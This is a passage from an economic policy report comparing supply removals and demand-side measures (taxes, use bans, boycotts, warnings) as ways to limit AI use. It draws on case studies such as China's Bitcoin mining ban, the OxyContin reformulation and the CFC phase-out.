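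In May 2021 China had 44 per cent of the world's Bitcoin hash rate, according to the blog post *The Great Mining Migration* (2021). The government announced a crackdown that month, officially to save coal, and by July the country's reported hash rate was zero. The table shows the worldwide total over time, using figures from that post and from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). Each monthly total is one country's hash rate divided by its share of the world's.

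| Date | Worldwide hash rate (EH/s) | Period measured |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | 161 | Month |
| 27 June 2021 | 57 | Day |
| August 2021 | 121 | Month |
| 21 December 2021 | 194 | Day |
| January 2022 | 188 | Month |
| February 2022 | 248 | Day (a record) |

Daily figures vary a lot, so the low point in June exaggerates the loss. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) puts the initial drop at 38 per cent, not much less than China's share, which suggests that most Chinese miners stopped. By late December, the total had almost returned to its old level.

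Without the ban, though, the network would probably have kept growing. It had grown by about 8 per cent in the four months before May, and at that pace it would have reached roughly 188 EH/s by January 2022, as it did. Four months is a short period for estimating a trend, but on this evidence the ban's effect on worldwide mining was no longer visible after about seven months.

Many of the machines moved abroad. *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023) describes trucks full of processors crossing the border from China, and Kazakh mining companies getting many calls from owners who wanted space. Between April and August, Kazakhstan's share of the world's hash rate rose from 8.2 to 18.1 per cent, and that of the United States from 16.8 to 35.4 per cent. Not all of the American growth came from the ban, since US miners had already increased their hash rate by two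 thirds between January and June. Kazakhstan's hash rate peaked in October, then fell after power cuts and an internet shutdown, and the government raised taxes on miners.

Reported mining also resumed inside China. The country's hash rate in the data jumped from zero in August to 30 EH/s in September, and by January it was about 40 EH/s, more than half the level before the ban. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubts that anyone could have built so much hidden capacity in a month, and thinks some miners had kept working all along, using software to disguise their location. Such disguises make the figures for individual countries unreliable but don't affect the worldwide total.

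The recovery was so complete because the ban didn't reduce the total reward for mining. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) explains that the network pays out the same number of bitcoins however many machines compete for them. If 38 per cent of the hash rate disappears, each remaining machine earns about 61 per cent more once the network has adjusted. Somebody will therefore find it profitable to replace the lost capacity unless the price of bitcoin falls permanently. The paper adds that a shortage of new machines could delay this. In 2021 the machines already existed and only had to be moved.

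Like mining machines, AI chips can cross borders, as the smuggling into China shows, and they earn more when others are taken out of use. But a mining machine needs little more than cheap electricity and an ordinary internet connection, while large AI models need fast links between thousands of chips. China's ban pushed existing mining machines abroad, whereas US export controls keep new chips out of China. The closest AI equivalent would be a country that banned AI data centres and let their owners sell the chips abroad. AI use worldwide would then probably recover about as fast as other countries could provide buildings and power.

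### OxyContin and the move to heroin

In the Bitcoin case, other suppliers replaced the missing good. When Purdue Pharma changed its painkiller OxyContin in 2010, no other supplier could replace the original version, so the OxyContin case shows more clearly how users switch to a different good.

OxyContin contains a large dose of the opioid oxycodone, which the pill releases over 12 hours. People who misused the original pill crushed it to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010, Purdue stopped shipping that version to pharmacies and replaced it with one that is hard to crush or dissolve. Patients who swallowed their pills whole could still take the drug as before. The change blocked one use of the product and left the rest available, much as Anthropic's classifiers do with Fable 5.

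Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, studied the effects by comparing American states. Before the new pill was introduced, the share of people who misused OxyContin ranged from 0.26 per cent in Illinois to 1.15 per cent in Rhode Island. Heroin deaths then rose most where misuse had been most common, as would be expected if the new pill drove people to heroin. Until 2010, heroin deaths had followed similar levels and trends in states with high and low misuse. They began to diverge the following year.

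Across the country, misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40 per cent between 2010 and 2014, while heroin deaths rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people. Alpert and colleagues estimate that the new pill may explain as much as 80 per cent of the increase in heroin deaths up to 2013. They found no net effect on overdose deaths from all drugs.

Deaths are an imperfect measure of use, however. Street heroin varies in strength and is more dangerous than a pill of known dose, so the same number of deaths could come from fewer users. Alpert and colleagues cite a survey of 153 people who had used OxyContin, in which a third replaced it with other drugs, mostly heroin, and only 3 per cent reported giving up drugs altogether. The sample is small and came from treatment programmes, so it may not represent users in general.

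After OxyContin was made harder to crush, some users switched to Opana ER, a similar prescription opioid that people could still crush. *Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation* (Graham, de New and colleagues, 2023) found that by January 2012 the increase in Opana ER use equalled about 41 per cent of the fall in OxyContin use. The proportion was close to 100 per cent in Tennessee and about 3 per cent in Maine. When Opana's maker also introduced a pill that was harder to crush, in February 2012, a second wave of users moved to heroin. Graham and colleagues estimate that if both pills had changed at the same time, instead of 18 months apart, heroin deaths in the states most exposed to OxyContin would have grown by up to a third less by 2016.

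Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, found that in the longer run, the states most exposed to the change had larger increases in deaths from cocaine and from fentanyl, a much stronger synthetic opioid. They conclude that the new customers helped illegal markets grow, which raised overdose deaths overall. Alpert, quoted by the American Economic Association, suggests more hopefully that the new pill might stop some people from ever starting to misuse opioids. That would be a real fall in demand, but it could take years to appear and would be hard to detect from counts of overdose deaths.

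Some researchers doubt that the new pill was the main cause. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* calls the findings on such policies mixed and cites research that dates the switch to heroin before 2010. Alpert and colleagues also found a slight rise in heroin deaths starting in 2007. But an earlier trend does not explain why deaths accelerated just after the change, or why they accelerated most in the states where OxyContin misuse had been highest.

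Addiction limits the comparison with AI. To find a replacement, a person in withdrawal will take risks that few businesses would take for a language model. But switching to another model is legal and often takes minutes, so it needs much less motivation. The more useful parallel is that a substitute can be more dangerous than the product it replaces. If users moved from a hosted model to an open-weight one without safeguards, the developer would record less misuse even though the misuse continued elsewhere.

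### Controls on the ingredients of drugs

A government can also restrict an ingredient instead of the finished product, as export controls on chips do for AI. American rules on methamphetamine provide two well-measured examples. Small laboratories can make the drug from pseudoephedrine, a chemical in ordinary cold medicines.

In mid-1995 the US government disrupted the supply of methamphetamine's main ingredients, which had a large but short-lived effect. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the drug's price tripled, its purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent, and amphetamine-related hospital admissions halved. The price returned to its old level within four months. Purity, admissions and arrests were close to their earlier levels within eighteen months.

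The second had a smaller effect on production and no visible effect on use. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states limited how much cold medicine a customer could buy, and most required buyers to show identification. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, used the different starting dates to separate the effect of these laws from nationwide trends. The laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36 per cent, but reduced output by only about 25 per cent because most of the laboratories they eliminated were small.

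Dobkin and colleagues found no evidence of a change in the price of methamphetamine, in drug arrests, or in the share of workers and hospital patients who tested positive. Imports from Mexico rose at about the same time and probably replaced the lost output. The laws still did some good by reducing toxic waste from home laboratories. A limit on AI data centres could likewise relieve a local power grid without changing how much AI people use.

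Controls on drug ingredients sometimes work. In *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray reviewed 26 studies of 37 such controls and judged 14 effective and 23 ineffective. The effects of those 14 lasted from a few months to seven years. After a 1989 US law required wholesalers to keep records of certain chemicals, the price of heroin rose 93 per cent, its purity fell 40 per cent, and supply stayed lower for two to five years.

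The review gives three reasons for the failures. Some measures restricted chemicals that producers were not using. Others, such as the cold-medicine laws, affected only small producers. In the remaining cases, suppliers found new ingredients or new routes. Rules on AI could fail for the same reasons, for example if they covered a type of chip that developers no longer need, or if they covered only small data centres while large ones continued elsewhere.

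A recent decline in fentanyl deaths may be another success. Driscoll (2026), in *Study: Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Led to Drop in Opioid Overdose Deaths*, summarises research by Kasey Vangelov, Peter Reuter and others. US fentanyl deaths peaked at about 73,000 in 2023, and by the end of 2024 the annual rate had fallen by more than a third. The researchers think Chinese restrictions on ingredients are the most likely cause. Canada had a similar decline despite very different drug policies, which makes American policy a less plausible explanation.

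Brookings' *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses* is more cautious and lists eight possible causes, and it would be easy to add more. The researchers themselves don't know how long the decline will last, because producers can still get other chemicals. Even if they are right about the cause, they have shown that fentanyl became scarcer and fewer people died, not that users wanted less of it.

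### Cutting Norway's oil output

Economists have estimated the effects of removing supply and of removing demand in the same market for oil, unlike for drugs and Bitcoin. In *Climate Policies in a Fossil Fuel Producing Country*, a 2014 working paper later published in the *Energy Journal*, Fæhn, Hagem and colleagues asked how Norway could best reduce global carbon emissions. Norway produces about 2 per cent of the world's oil and uses less than 0.3 per cent.

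The results come from a model, not from an actual cut. Fæhn and colleagues treat OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, as a single dominant producer, and assume long-run elasticities of 0.5 for both oil demand and supply from other producers. The table shows how worldwide emissions change when Norway cuts its extraction or its consumption by enough oil to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide.

| Effect on worldwide emissions, in tonnes | Norway extracts less | Norway consumes less |
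|---|---|---|
| The cut itself | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Response of the world oil market | +0.55 | +0.45 |
| Switching between oil and other fuels | +0.09 | −0.09 |
| Emissions from extracting fuel | +0.01 | −0.04 |
| Net change | −0.35 | −0.68 |

When Norway extracts less oil, the price rises and other producers replace 55 per cent of the missing oil, close to the 50 per cent that the simple leakage formula gives when the two elasticities are equal. The higher price also leads some users to burn coal and gas instead. When Norway consumes less oil, the price falls and other countries use more, which cancels 45 per cent of the saving. But cheaper oil also displaces some coal and gas, so the net effect is almost twice as large.

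Even so, Fæhn and colleagues recommend that Norway achieve about two thirds of its reduction by extracting less. Some of its ageing fields earn so little that closing them costs almost nothing, while reducing the use of cars and lorries is expensive. In their example, relying only on cutting consumption would more than double the cost. Removing supply can therefore be worthwhile despite high leakage if giving up that supply costs little.

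The model compares long-run outcomes and doesn't follow the market from year to year, so it gives no recovery time. Its results also depend heavily on the assumed elasticities. Demand for AI as a whole seems likely to be much less elastic than the model assumes for oil, so leakage would be higher than for Norwegian oil, except perhaps while chip factories were full.

### The phase-out of ozone-damaging gases

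Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit the production and use of such gases. Rich countries ended almost all production of CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, and with small exceptions it has not resumed.

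The treaty prevented most leakage because every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Members agreed not to trade in the gases with countries outside the treaty, so countries gained little by staying out, and a common fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. A producer who wanted to keep making CFCs therefore had few countries to move to and few legal customers.

Chemical companies developed other gases to replace CFCs in most uses, and manufacturers redesigned their products to use them. Demand for CFCs fell even though people wanted refrigerators as much as ever. The treaty gave companies more reason to invest in substitutes, since they knew CFCs would disappear, and the substitutes made the treaty easier to follow. Some of the replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments later had to limit those as well.

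Some demand for CFCs remained. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Some producers evidently still found it worth making. Emissions fell again after the discovery. Scientists could detect the violation because CFCs accumulate in the atmosphere and can be measured there, but a hidden training run leaves no such trace.

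The larger difference between CFCs and AI is that the ozone damage from CFCs was a side effect that no customer wanted, so a substitute could remove it and still do everything customers needed. This is sometimes possible with AI. A model that refuses to help with cyberattacks may suit an accountant. But the skills that make a model good at finding and fixing software faults also make it good at exploiting them, so a substitute without those skills would not satisfy the customers who need them.

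### Conditions for a lasting removal

These cases suggest five conditions that make a removal more likely to last. Because the cases come from a few very different markets, the conditions are more useful as questions to ask about a proposed measure than as a formula for predicting its effect.

| Condition | Evidence from other goods | How to check it for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The rule binds nearly everyone who could supply the good | True of CFCs; untrue of Bitcoin mining and methamphetamine | Measure what share of capable models and advanced chips lies outside the rule, and whether it is growing |
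| Users have an acceptable substitute without the same harm | True of most uses of CFCs; untrue of OxyContin | Follow users who lose access and record which models they choose and what safeguards those have |
| Producers cannot easily replace or move what the rule restricts | True for some years of the chemicals in the 1989 law; untrue of mining machines and cold medicine | Estimate how many months a developer would need to get other chips or move to another country |
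| The reward for supplying the good does not stay high | Bitcoin's reward survived the ban; legal sales of CFCs largely disappeared | Watch chip rents, token prices and orders for new factories after the removal |
| Outsiders can detect violations | True of CFCs; only partly true of mining in China | Test whether inspectors can find a hidden cluster of a known size |

A treaty could do most about the first and third conditions, which determine how much supply returns. A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, so a rule that bound those companies and their governments would be harder to escape than China's ban on mining. The second and fourth conditions depend more on what buyers want. If buyers had no substitute they would accept, a treaty could keep use down only while governments enforced it.

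## How measures aimed at demand compare

Taxes, bans on particular uses, boycotts and public warnings act on buyers instead of suppliers. If they work, sellers receive a lower price and have less reason to expand, whereas removing supply gives them more reason to expand. There is less evidence on these measures than on removals because governments have enacted few of them for AI, and most of those are recent.

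### What happens when buyers want less

Suppose buyers want R fewer units at every price. At the old price, sellers now have R units too many, so the price falls. If it falls by x per cent, sellers offer E<sub>s</sub> × x per cent less and buyers take E<sub>d</sub> × x per cent more, until the two responses close the gap. Use therefore falls by R × E<sub>s</sub> / (E<sub>s</sub> + E<sub>d</sub>). The formula for removing supply is the same, except that it has E<sub>d</sub> on top instead of E<sub>s</sub>.

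The table uses the earlier numbers, with R at 10 units out of 100 and E<sub>d</sub> at 1.

| Situation | E<sub>s</sub> | Fall in use if suppliers lose 10 units | Fall in use if buyers want 10 units less | Price change in each case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip plants are full | 0.1 | 9.1 | 0.9 | Up or down 9.1% |
| Producers have some room to expand | 1 | 5 | 5 | Up or down 5% |
| Years later, with new plants open | 3 | 2.5 | 7.5 | Up or down 2.5% |

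While supply is nearly fixed, removal reduces use more than an equal fall in demand would, but it reduces use less once producers can adjust. The two are equally effective when E<sub>s</sub> equals E<sub>d</sub>. Since E<sub>d</sub> for AI as a whole is probably well below 1, reducing demand may become more effective than removal sooner than the table suggests. If E<sub>d</sub> is 0.1 and E<sub>s</sub> is 1, removing 10 units reduces use by only 0.9, while a 10-unit fall in demand reduces it by 9.1. This is because buyers who care little about the price keep buying when removal raises it and don't buy much more when a fall in demand lowers it.

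If sellers are rationing AI at a fixed price, a fall in demand may not reduce use. In the earlier example, buyers wanted 100 units at $10 but could get only 80. If demand at that price falls to 90, the shortage shrinks from 20 units to 10 and use stays at 80. A modest fall in demand during the compute shortage of 2026 might therefore not have shown up in usage statistics.

A fall in demand in one country also leaks. Prest (2022), in *Partners, Not Rivals*, gives the example of fuel-economy standards, which lower the world price of oil and so encourage people elsewhere to burn more. He points out that critics usually raise leakage as an objection to limits on supply but forget it when assessing limits on demand. The share that leaks to other buyers is E<sub>d</sub> / (E<sub>s</sub> + E<sub>d</sub>), or about nine tenths in the first row of the table. If European companies lost interest in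 AI while every chip plant was full, most of the chips they no longer wanted would go to customers elsewhere at a lower price.

The formula takes the fall in demand as given. In practice, somebody has to bring it about, and that is the hard part.

### Taxes on tokens and AI revenue

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists electricity, water, tokens, compute and profits among the things a government could tax, and notes that AI firms may pass the cost on to their customers. How much they pass on depends on the elasticities of demand (E<sub>d</sub>) and supply (E<sub>s</sub>). If E<sub>d</sub> is 0.1 and E<sub>s</sub> is 1, customers bear about 91% of the tax.

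A tax is also less effective when customers care little about the price. At any price the seller receives, a 10 per cent tax makes customers want about 10 per cent less if E<sub>d</sub> is 1, but only about 1 per cent less if E<sub>d</sub> is 0.1. A tax therefore lacks the advantage that other demand measures have when demand is inelastic.

The proposals so far are too small to change use much. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill by three members of the US House of Representatives. Large AI companies would pay 2 per cent of the value of their tokens or 3 per cent of their AI revenue, whichever is more, and the rates would rise as unemployment climbs above 5 per cent. If E<sub>d</sub> is 0.1 and E<sub>s</sub> is 1, a 3 per cent tax reduces use by about 0.3 per cent. Even if E<sub>d</sub> is 1 and E<sub>s</sub> is 3, use falls by only about 2 per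 cent.

The bill's sponsors want to raise money for jobs in fields such as construction and care, rather than to cut AI use sharply. Amodei has also suggested a 3 per cent tax on revenue from the use of models. Senator Sanders proposes a one-time 50 per cent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which would give Americans shares in the companies. Because this tax doesn't depend on how much AI the companies sell, it would give customers little reason to use less.

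The design of a token tax affects which models people choose. Digital Today reports that the investor Mark Cuban proposed a federal tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens. The cheapest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cost $0.10 per million input tokens in late 2026, so a tax near 50 cents could make their input several times as expensive. Fable 5's output, at $50 per million tokens, would cost only about 1 per cent more. The tax would make routine work much more expensive but barely affect the most capable models, which worry governments most.

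Cuban would also exempt open-source models and models that people run on their own devices. Many users of cheap hosted models could switch to those to avoid the tax, so taxed use might fall a good deal while total use hardly changed. A tax on the value of tokens, as in the House bill, avoids the first problem, but legislators must still define what it covers. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) quotes the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asking how anyone would identify a single token. Developers also divide text into tokens differently, so two companies could owe different amounts for the same document.

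In *Position*, a paper on token taxes, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) recommend a surcharge at the point of sale, so that a country taxes the AI its residents use even if the model runs abroad. A company then could not avoid the tax by moving its data centre. They argue that governments could enforce the surcharge through the systems they might use to monitor compute, but few of those systems exist yet.

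Nobody has observed how users respond to an AI tax, but *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25 per cent.

| Response to a 25 per cent price rise | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Keep their plan | 43.5% |
| Move to a cheaper plan | 21.7% |
| Switch to a competitor | 20.3% |
| Stop using AI tools | 14.5% |

The last group is only 10 people, and people often threaten to cancel a subscription and then keep it. A tax on every provider would also make switching less attractive than the question assumed, so some of the users who said they would switch might stay, and others might give up AI. The survey still suggests that household subscribers may be more sensitive to price than businesses. But most people who use chatbots pay nothing, so a tax would affect them only if companies tightened the limits on free accounts.

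Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, argue that a tax that greatly reduces AI use leaves little to tax, so one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI. They would prefer higher taxes on capital income in general. A further problem with taxing training compute is that developers need less of it for the same result as their methods improve, so they may owe less even as their models get better.

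Economists also disagree about whether reducing AI use is desirable. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) argues that automation lowers prices and so creates work elsewhere, and recommends training and better unemployment insurance instead of a tax. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, find that in their model a government should start taxing AI when it becomes good enough that office workers consider moving to manual jobs. Both arguments are about work and income, and don't weigh the danger that a very capable model might cause a disaster, which is the main reason for many of the removals in this report.

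### Taxes on data centres

Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, has enacted a tax on the electricity its data centres use. National Law Review's *Virginia Adds Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) gives the rate as 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 to June 2028. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so the tax adds about 1.5 cents an hour to the cost of running it. That is about half a per cent of the October 2026 market rent of $2.74 an hour, and an increase of that size is unlikely to change anybody's use of AI.

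The law also limits total revenue from the tax to $600 million a year and refunds anything above that to the operators. Data centres in the state reach the limit when they use about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours in a year, an average of 6.2 gigawatts. Beyond that point, the industry as a whole pays no additional tax for using more electricity. Broadband Breakfast's *Virginia Lawmakers Strike Data Center Tax Deal After Budget Standoff* (2026) reports that the state expects $1.2 billion over two years, so its budget assumes that the data centres will reach the limit in both years.

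Virginia also kept a sales-tax exemption for data-centre equipment. The exemption costs the state about $1.9 billion a year, three times what the new tax can raise, so on balance Virginia still subsidizes companies to build. Mondaq's *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* reports that operators invested $48.6 billion there in the 2025 fiscal year.

Other states have reduced their subsidies. Arizona froze its exemption through 2029 (Priest, 2026, *Data centers dominated 2026 session*). TechRadar's *‘They seem to have more money than God’* reports that Ohio stopped taking applications for its exemption after it cost $1.6 billion in a year instead of the expected $136 million. Ending a subsidy raises a builder's costs just as a new tax would. But a company can build in a state that still offers a subsidy, so these decisions probably affect where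 data centres go more than how many there are.

A federal tax would be harder to avoid. Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) summarises the proposals. Senator Ron Wyden, who will chair the Senate's tax-writing committee from 2027, wants to tax data centres' gross revenue at a rate he has not yet set. Senator Ruben Gallego suggests 10 per cent. Senator Bernie Moreno's tax would equal any state or local subsidies a data centre had received, cancelling their benefit. All three proposals would also stop data centres from deducting the full cost of new equipment in the first year.

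The law firm Akin thinks Congress is unlikely to pass any of these proposals as a separate law but could include parts of them in a larger one. Its *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) considers the limits on deductions the easiest to pass. A narrow version would raise an estimated $29.9 billion over ten years, or about $3 billion a year nationwide. That annual amount is 6 per cent of what operators invested in Virginia alone in 2025.

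A tax on revenue could do more, because companies owe it even when they make little profit. A data centre that makes $10 of profit on every $100 of revenue would lose $3 of that profit to a 3 per cent tax unless it could raise its prices. The Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden’s Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* warns that the total tax on data centres could exceed their profits in some places. If so, the tax would eventually discourage construction, but American users could still buy AI from data centres abroad.

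A federal law signed in December 2026 makes new data centres more expensive but easier to build. AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* reports that owners must pay for the extra electricity supply their data centres need or build their own, while faster permits and limits on lawsuits help them start sooner. Because customers are waiting for capacity, starting sooner may well matter more than the added cost.

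### Bans on uses, procurement and liability

A government can forbid a use of AI without withdrawing the model. The European Union's AI Act has prohibited several practices since February 2025, including social scoring (rating people by their behaviour and treating them badly as a result) and most use of AI to infer the emotions of employees or students. The law bars companies from selling systems for these purposes, so it also limits supply. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

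Banning an AI practice can end legal demand for products designed for it. For example, an employer who can't lawfully read workers' emotions won't buy software to do it. But the banned practices probably account for a tiny share of AI use, and the compute they would have needed can serve other customers. There appears to be no reliable measurement of how much use the EU's bans prevented, partly because nobody knows how many employers would have bought the banned systems.

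A 2026 California measure limits employers' ability to dismiss workers on the basis of AI alone. An employer can comply by having a manager review each decision, so the AI may do as much work as before. The measure is therefore a weak way to reduce demand for AI, except where the cost of review makes the software not worth buying. It may still protect workers if the manager really considers each case.

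Governments also buy AI, so they can reduce demand by not buying it. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense used this power against Anthropic. KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted legal guarantees that the military would not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government refused and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Within hours OpenAI had agreed to take over the work, so the government continued to buy AI, but from a company whose terms it accepted.

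A procurement rule is more likely to change which AI products are sold than how much people use AI. If a government buys only systems that pass certain safety tests, suppliers may build all their systems to that standard. The government's influence depends on how much it buys. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store*, puts OpenAI's Pentagon contract at $200 million, while OpenAI's annualised revenue had already passed $20 billion.

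*Liability* makes somebody pay for the harm that AI causes. If a company expects one task in 10,000 to go wrong and cost it $10,000, each task costs it an extra $1 on average. It will stop using AI for tasks where the benefit is less than the added cost, or check the results more carefully. Liability raises the cost of risky uses most, whereas a tax raises the cost of every use. An extra $1 per task would make AI too expensive for sorting emails but would matter little for legal advice. Liability would probably add less than $1 to the cost of sorting an email, though, because a mistake would rarely cost anyone $10,000.

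Courts have already held users responsible for AI's mistakes. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting a document that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer because the chatbot on its website had given the customer wrong information about fares. These rulings may have made other users more careful, but courts have since found invented citations in hundreds of filings. Lawyers evidently kept using AI, and did not always check what it wrote, despite the small risk of a modest fine.

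### The boycott of ChatGPT

OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon led to the largest consumer boycott of an AI product so far. A campaign called QuitGPT claimed more than 2.5 million participants by early March 2026. Caswell reports in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* that the figure had reached four million by June. The campaign counts people who shared its message as well as those who cancelled, so the number who stopped using ChatGPT is unknown and probably lower.

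*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives estimates from the app-tracking company Sensor Tower. On Saturday 28 February, almost four times as many Americans removed the ChatGPT app as on the day before. The app's daily users in the United States fell by 13 per cent over the same day, but people use such apps less at weekends. Compared with a week earlier, the fall was only about 2 per cent.

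Meanwhile, Claude's American downloads grew by 37 per cent on the Friday and 51 per cent on the Saturday. Euronews' *Cancel ChatGPT AI boycott surges after OpenAI Pentagon military deal* (2026) reports that the campaign encouraged people to switch to Claude, Google's Gemini or one of several privacy-focused chatbots, so the boycott was aimed at one company rather than at AI in general.

Use of chatbot apps as a whole did not fall. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a monthly report on mobile apps, found that the market grew by 5 per cent from February to March, while Claude's share of daily users among the seven largest apps rose from about 4 to 10 per cent. If the market figure counts daily users of the same seven apps, then for every 100 users in February there were 105 in March, with Claude rising from about 4 to 10.5 and the other six apps together falling from about 96 to 94.5.

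These totals probably count a person twice if they use two apps, so some of the growth may have come from people who tried Claude and kept ChatGPT. Apptopia also doesn't count use through websites or by businesses. There is no sign in the data of a large group giving up AI altogether, but a few thousand people doing so would be hard to detect.

The boycott doesn't explain all of Claude's growth either. Claude's American share had already risen from 1.5 per cent in January to almost 4 per cent in February, mostly before OpenAI's deal, according to the previous edition of *Gen AI Chatbots*. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* reports that Similarweb, another company that measures internet traffic, gave a similar caution.

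The loss was small for OpenAI. Alberto (2026) calculates in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* that even 10 million departures would have been about 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users. In June, Hale (2026) reported in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* that ChatGPT had more than a billion monthly users, although competitors were growing faster.

Alberto quotes the historian Rutger Bregman, an early supporter of the campaign, who argues that boycotts succeed when they have a narrow target and people have good alternatives. A boycott of all AI would have neither. People can make a political point by leaving ChatGPT for Claude with almost no inconvenience, but if they give up every chatbot, they have to do the work without one.

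### Warnings and public opinion

Information can reduce demand if people learn that a product is worse or more dangerous than they thought. Smoking is the best-known success. The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 42 per cent in 1965 to about 12 per cent in the early 2020s, after decades of health warnings, taxes and bans on smoking in public places. The effect of the warnings is hard to separate from that of the taxes and bans. Smokers also had a strong reason to listen, because cigarettes damage their own health. Most of the harm from a cyberattack carried out with AI falls on others, so a warning gives the user less reason to stop.

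Experiments show that warnings can change what people think about AI. In a study published in 2025, Hoes and Gilardi showed headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Those who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophes. The study didn't measure whether they used AI less as a result.

Seeing software make mistakes can also lead people to avoid it. In experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), participants chose between an algorithm's forecasts and a person's, and could earn money for accuracy. Those who had seen the algorithm make errors were less willing to rely on it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person. In later experiments, participants were much more willing to use an algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. Users can edit a chatbot's output, so its errors may put them off less than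 the first experiments suggest.

People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In 2025 the research organisation METR asked 16 experienced programmers to do some tasks with AI tools and some without. They took 19 per cent longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 per cent faster. Poor performance that users can't notice won't reduce their demand unless somebody measures it for them. AI coding tools have improved a lot since then, so a programmer who learned of this result in late 2026 would have little reason to stop using them.

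Many people who would accept slower AI development still use AI, and its use is growing. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Gallup also found that the share of employees who used AI at work at least a few times a year rose from 21 per cent in 2023 to 40 per cent in 2025. Even if everyone in the other 20 per cent used AI at work, many of the employees who used it must have supported keeping the rules.

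These positions are compatible. One person who stops using AI loses the benefit without slowing its development. The same person may gladly vote for a rule that binds everyone. People can also like current models and fear the ones that might come next.

The pattern was similar for data centres in 2026. A CBS exit poll at the midterm elections, cited by Mayer Brown, found that 76 per cent of voters would oppose a new data centre in their community. Akin reports that voters favoured limits on data centres in 52 of 53 local ballot measures. Many of these voters were worried about electricity bills and noise, and people can oppose a nearby data centre without opposing AI. Their opinions seem much more likely to lead to limits on supply than to a fall in demand.

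### Measures that weaken the wish to race

Measures that make developers and governments less afraid of falling behind could lower their demand for training compute in particular. In the assurance game, a developer holds back only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. *Verification*, or checking that others keep an agreement, makes this easier to believe. In the earlier example with four rivals, inspections that raised each one's chance of holding back from 80 to 95 per cent would raise the chance that all four hold back from 41 to 81 per cent.

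A *security assurance*, a promise to protect a country that gives something up, makes being left behind less frightening. Suppose it raises the score of a developer that holds back alone from 1 to 1.5. Holding back then averages 1.5 + 2.5*p* and proceeding still averages 2 + *p*, so to favor holding back, the developer need only believe that its rival has more than a one in three chance of doing the same. If the score rises to 2, holding back is at least as good as proceeding whatever the rival does.

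Shared access could even help in the prisoner's dilemma, where proceeding alone scores highest. Suppose any developer that proceeds alone must give its rival equal use of the new model. Both then score 2.5, instead of 4 for the developer that proceeds and 1 for its rival. Each developer now does better by holding back, scoring 3 instead of 2.5 if its rival holds back and 2.5 instead of 2 if its rival proceeds. Such a rule would be hard to enforce, because a developer with a powerful new model would have a strong incentive to keep it to itself.

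The history of nuclear weapons suggests that assurances sometimes work. South Korea gave up a weapons programme in the 1970s under American pressure and kept American protection. Britain and France tested their first nuclear weapons as members of NATO, so the alliance's protection was not enough for them. Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances about its borders, and Russia invaded it in 2014. Some governments may therefore doubt similar promises about AI.

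None of these measures makes ordinary customers want less AI. Shared access may increase demand, since more countries could use the best models. But if governments stopped building national AI programmes as insurance, demand for chips would fall even as use of existing models grew.

### Removal and demand measures side by side

The entries describe typical cases. Particular measures can differ a good deal, especially taxes and bans on single uses.

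| | Removing supply | Reducing demand |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Immediate for a hosted model, slower for chips because buyers keep those they have | Quick for a tax once it is law, often years for habits and opinions |
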